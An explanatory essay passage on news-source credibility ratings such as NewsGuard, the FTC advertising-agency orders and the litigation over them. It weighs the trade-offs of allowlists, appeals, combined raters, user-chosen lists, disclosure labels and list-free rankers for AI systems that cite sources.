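In April 2026, the FTC and eight states accused three more advertising groups, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, of colluding on a common standard for "misinformation". According to Proskauer's *FTC focus ad deal signals viewpoint suppression is a risk*, the companies settled on similar terms without admitting liability. A federal court approved the orders.

NewsGuard had sued the FTC in February. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that on 16 April the FTC dropped its demand for documents, saying the settlements had made them unnecessary. NewsGuard replied that the settlements made matters worse by keeping it from selling to the agencies. Judge Dabney Friedrich declined to block the FTC's actions while the case continued because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed.

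NewsGuard's lawyer argued the appeal on 6 October 2026, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges questioned him about what harm the company had suffered. News coverage up to early December mentions no decision.

So no court has ruled that NewsGuard's ratings are biased or illegal. The orders limit how advertising agencies choose where to place ads, but they don't stop NewsGuard from publishing ratings or AI companies from using them. In July 2026 the FTC was also taking comments on a draft policy about the accuracy of AI answers. Mike Masnick, a strong critic of the agency, argues in Techdirt's *unfair and deceptive* series that the policy would let the FTC punish AI companies for answers it considers "woke".

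### Small, local and new sites

The dispute over left and right draws attention away from sites that raters never assess. NewsGuard chooses most sites by web traffic, and claims that the sources it covers receive more than 95% of engagement. The sites it leaves out are therefore mostly small, and probably include many local papers, specialist blogs and outlets in languages with few speakers.

An allowlist excludes unrated sites just as it excludes propaganda sites. A rater can therefore assess sites fairly and still supply an allowlist biased towards big sites, if those are the ones it mostly rates.

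Sources in small languages are also harder to rate because raters need people who can read them. The nine countries in Lühring's study mostly use English, French, German or Italian, so its findings may not apply to a language such as Icelandic. A small country may also have only one group of raters, which makes each omission matter more. The Icelandic list that left out the national public broadcaster had no competing list to correct it.

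NewsGuard lets a site less than a year old pass its corrections criterion without having published a correction, provided the analyst finds no clear falsehoods. But a new site must first attract enough visitors for NewsGuard to rate it, which is harder if search tools already exclude it. Local outlets can also lose points for reasons unrelated to accuracy. NewsGuard admits that a highly professional site in a dangerous country may score 95 instead of 100 because it can't safely name its journalists. Losing five points does little harm to that site, but it could put a site with a few other failings below a cut-off.

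A rating that is correct for a whole site can still be wrong for a single article. Lin and colleagues note that low-rated sites often republish accurate reports from agencies such as the Associated Press, while a factually reliable newspaper can publish slanted articles. They accept this loss of precision because checking every article would take too long. An AI system has an advantage over a person with a browser extension because it can look for the same agency report on a better-rated site, but it can't do that when a poorly rated site has the only report of a local event.

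### What each remedy gives up

Published criteria let outsiders check whether a rater follows its own rules, but dishonest publishers can also use them to appear credible. A propaganda site can name an editor, label its ads and correct an occasional trivial mistake without becoming more truthful. NewsGuard reports that more than 2,000 sites have improved their practices after dealing with its analysts. While some of those changes will have helped readers, others may only have raised a site's score.

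Appeals can correct mistakes, but they take staff time and favour publishers who can afford to pursue them. A national broadcaster has lawyers to contest a rating, while the editor of a village newsletter may never learn that the newsletter has been rated. If the rater gives in too easily, powerful outlets will get better scores than their work deserves. An independent appeals panel would help, but the rater would give up some control over its judgements.

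Using several competing lists reduces the influence of any one rater. Suppose three raters each wrongly reject 10% of good sites, and a developer excludes a site only if at least two of them reject it. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance of wrongly excluding a good site is:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three raters each misjudge 10% of sources and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote misjudges only 2.8%. But the rate stays at 10% if all three make the same mistakes, so combining raters helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ. A list from three organisations with similar staff and standards offers less protection than it seems to.

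The developer also loses coverage, because many sites have only one rating. Lin and colleagues used a program to estimate the missing scores. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* combines lists ranging from 13 to 11,519 domains and requires each rater to be committed to non-partisanship. The largest list is almost exactly the size of the one Lin and colleagues assembled. If they are the same list, some raters may be counted twice, once directly and once through that list.

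Letting users choose their own lists avoids imposing one view on everyone. Brave's Goggles already work this way in web search, and the FTC's advertising orders allow something similar for individual clients. But people can choose badly. Bhadani, Flammini and colleagues (2020) cite research showing that some people strongly prefer content that matches their views, so the users who most need better sources may be the least likely to choose them. Many others will never change the default list, so whoever picked it decides for them.

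Disclosure without exclusion keeps every site available and shows readers each site's rating or owner. NewsGuard's browser extension, for example, puts a score beside each link. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that such labels discourage people from sharing false claims on social media. But disclosure gives up most of the protection a list could give an AI system, because the system may already have repeated a false claim by the time the reader sees the label. It suits disputed but serious outlets better than known propaganda sites.

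Bhadani and colleagues propose promoting sites whose visitors have diverse political views, on the theory that such sites tend to be more reliable. This ranking signal needs no judgement about a site's content and would be hard to accuse of favouring one party, but it would penalise a good newspaper that serves a politically uniform town. It also requires data on what people read and how they vote, which many people would rather keep private. Bhadani and colleagues tested the idea against expert ratings of reliability, so they still needed a list to show that it worked.

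Letting anyone see why a site is on or off the list seems worthwhile whatever else a developer does, because it takes little effort compared with the other remedies. An AI service would have to publish both the list and the criteria. A company that licenses ratings may not be free to do so, as the dash in Lin and colleagues' table shows.

### Is a ranker without a list more neutral?

A ranking program can favour some sites even without a list. Link-based ranking favours prominent sites, and *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* found that several language models consistently preferred particular sources, sometimes enough to outweigh the content. The preferences persisted even when the researchers told the models to avoid them. The experiments identified outlets by details such as their website, number of followers and year of founding, which are better indicators of a source's prominence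 than of whether a given article is true.

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that AI search engines cited a wider range of sites than traditional ones but did no better on credibility or political neutrality. When publishers block AI crawlers, this can also skew the results, even if no one at the AI company intends it.

A ranker's neutrality is difficult to measure without using the disputed lists. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), for example, judges the reliability of the sites that models cite by their NewsGuard scores, and infers each site's political leaning from the Democrats and Republicans who shared it on Twitter. These are sensible choices, but a ranker with the same biases as NewsGuard would look reliable in such an audit. Auditors could also collect ratings from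 a politically balanced group of ordinary Republicans and Democrats, and check whether the system still looked good by those ratings.

A published list lets a publisher find its own name, read the reasons given and dispute them. If a ranker that works without a list never shows a publisher's pages, the publisher, and even the company that built the ranker, may be unable to tell whether the cause is a weak article, a technical fault or a preference the model picked up in training.
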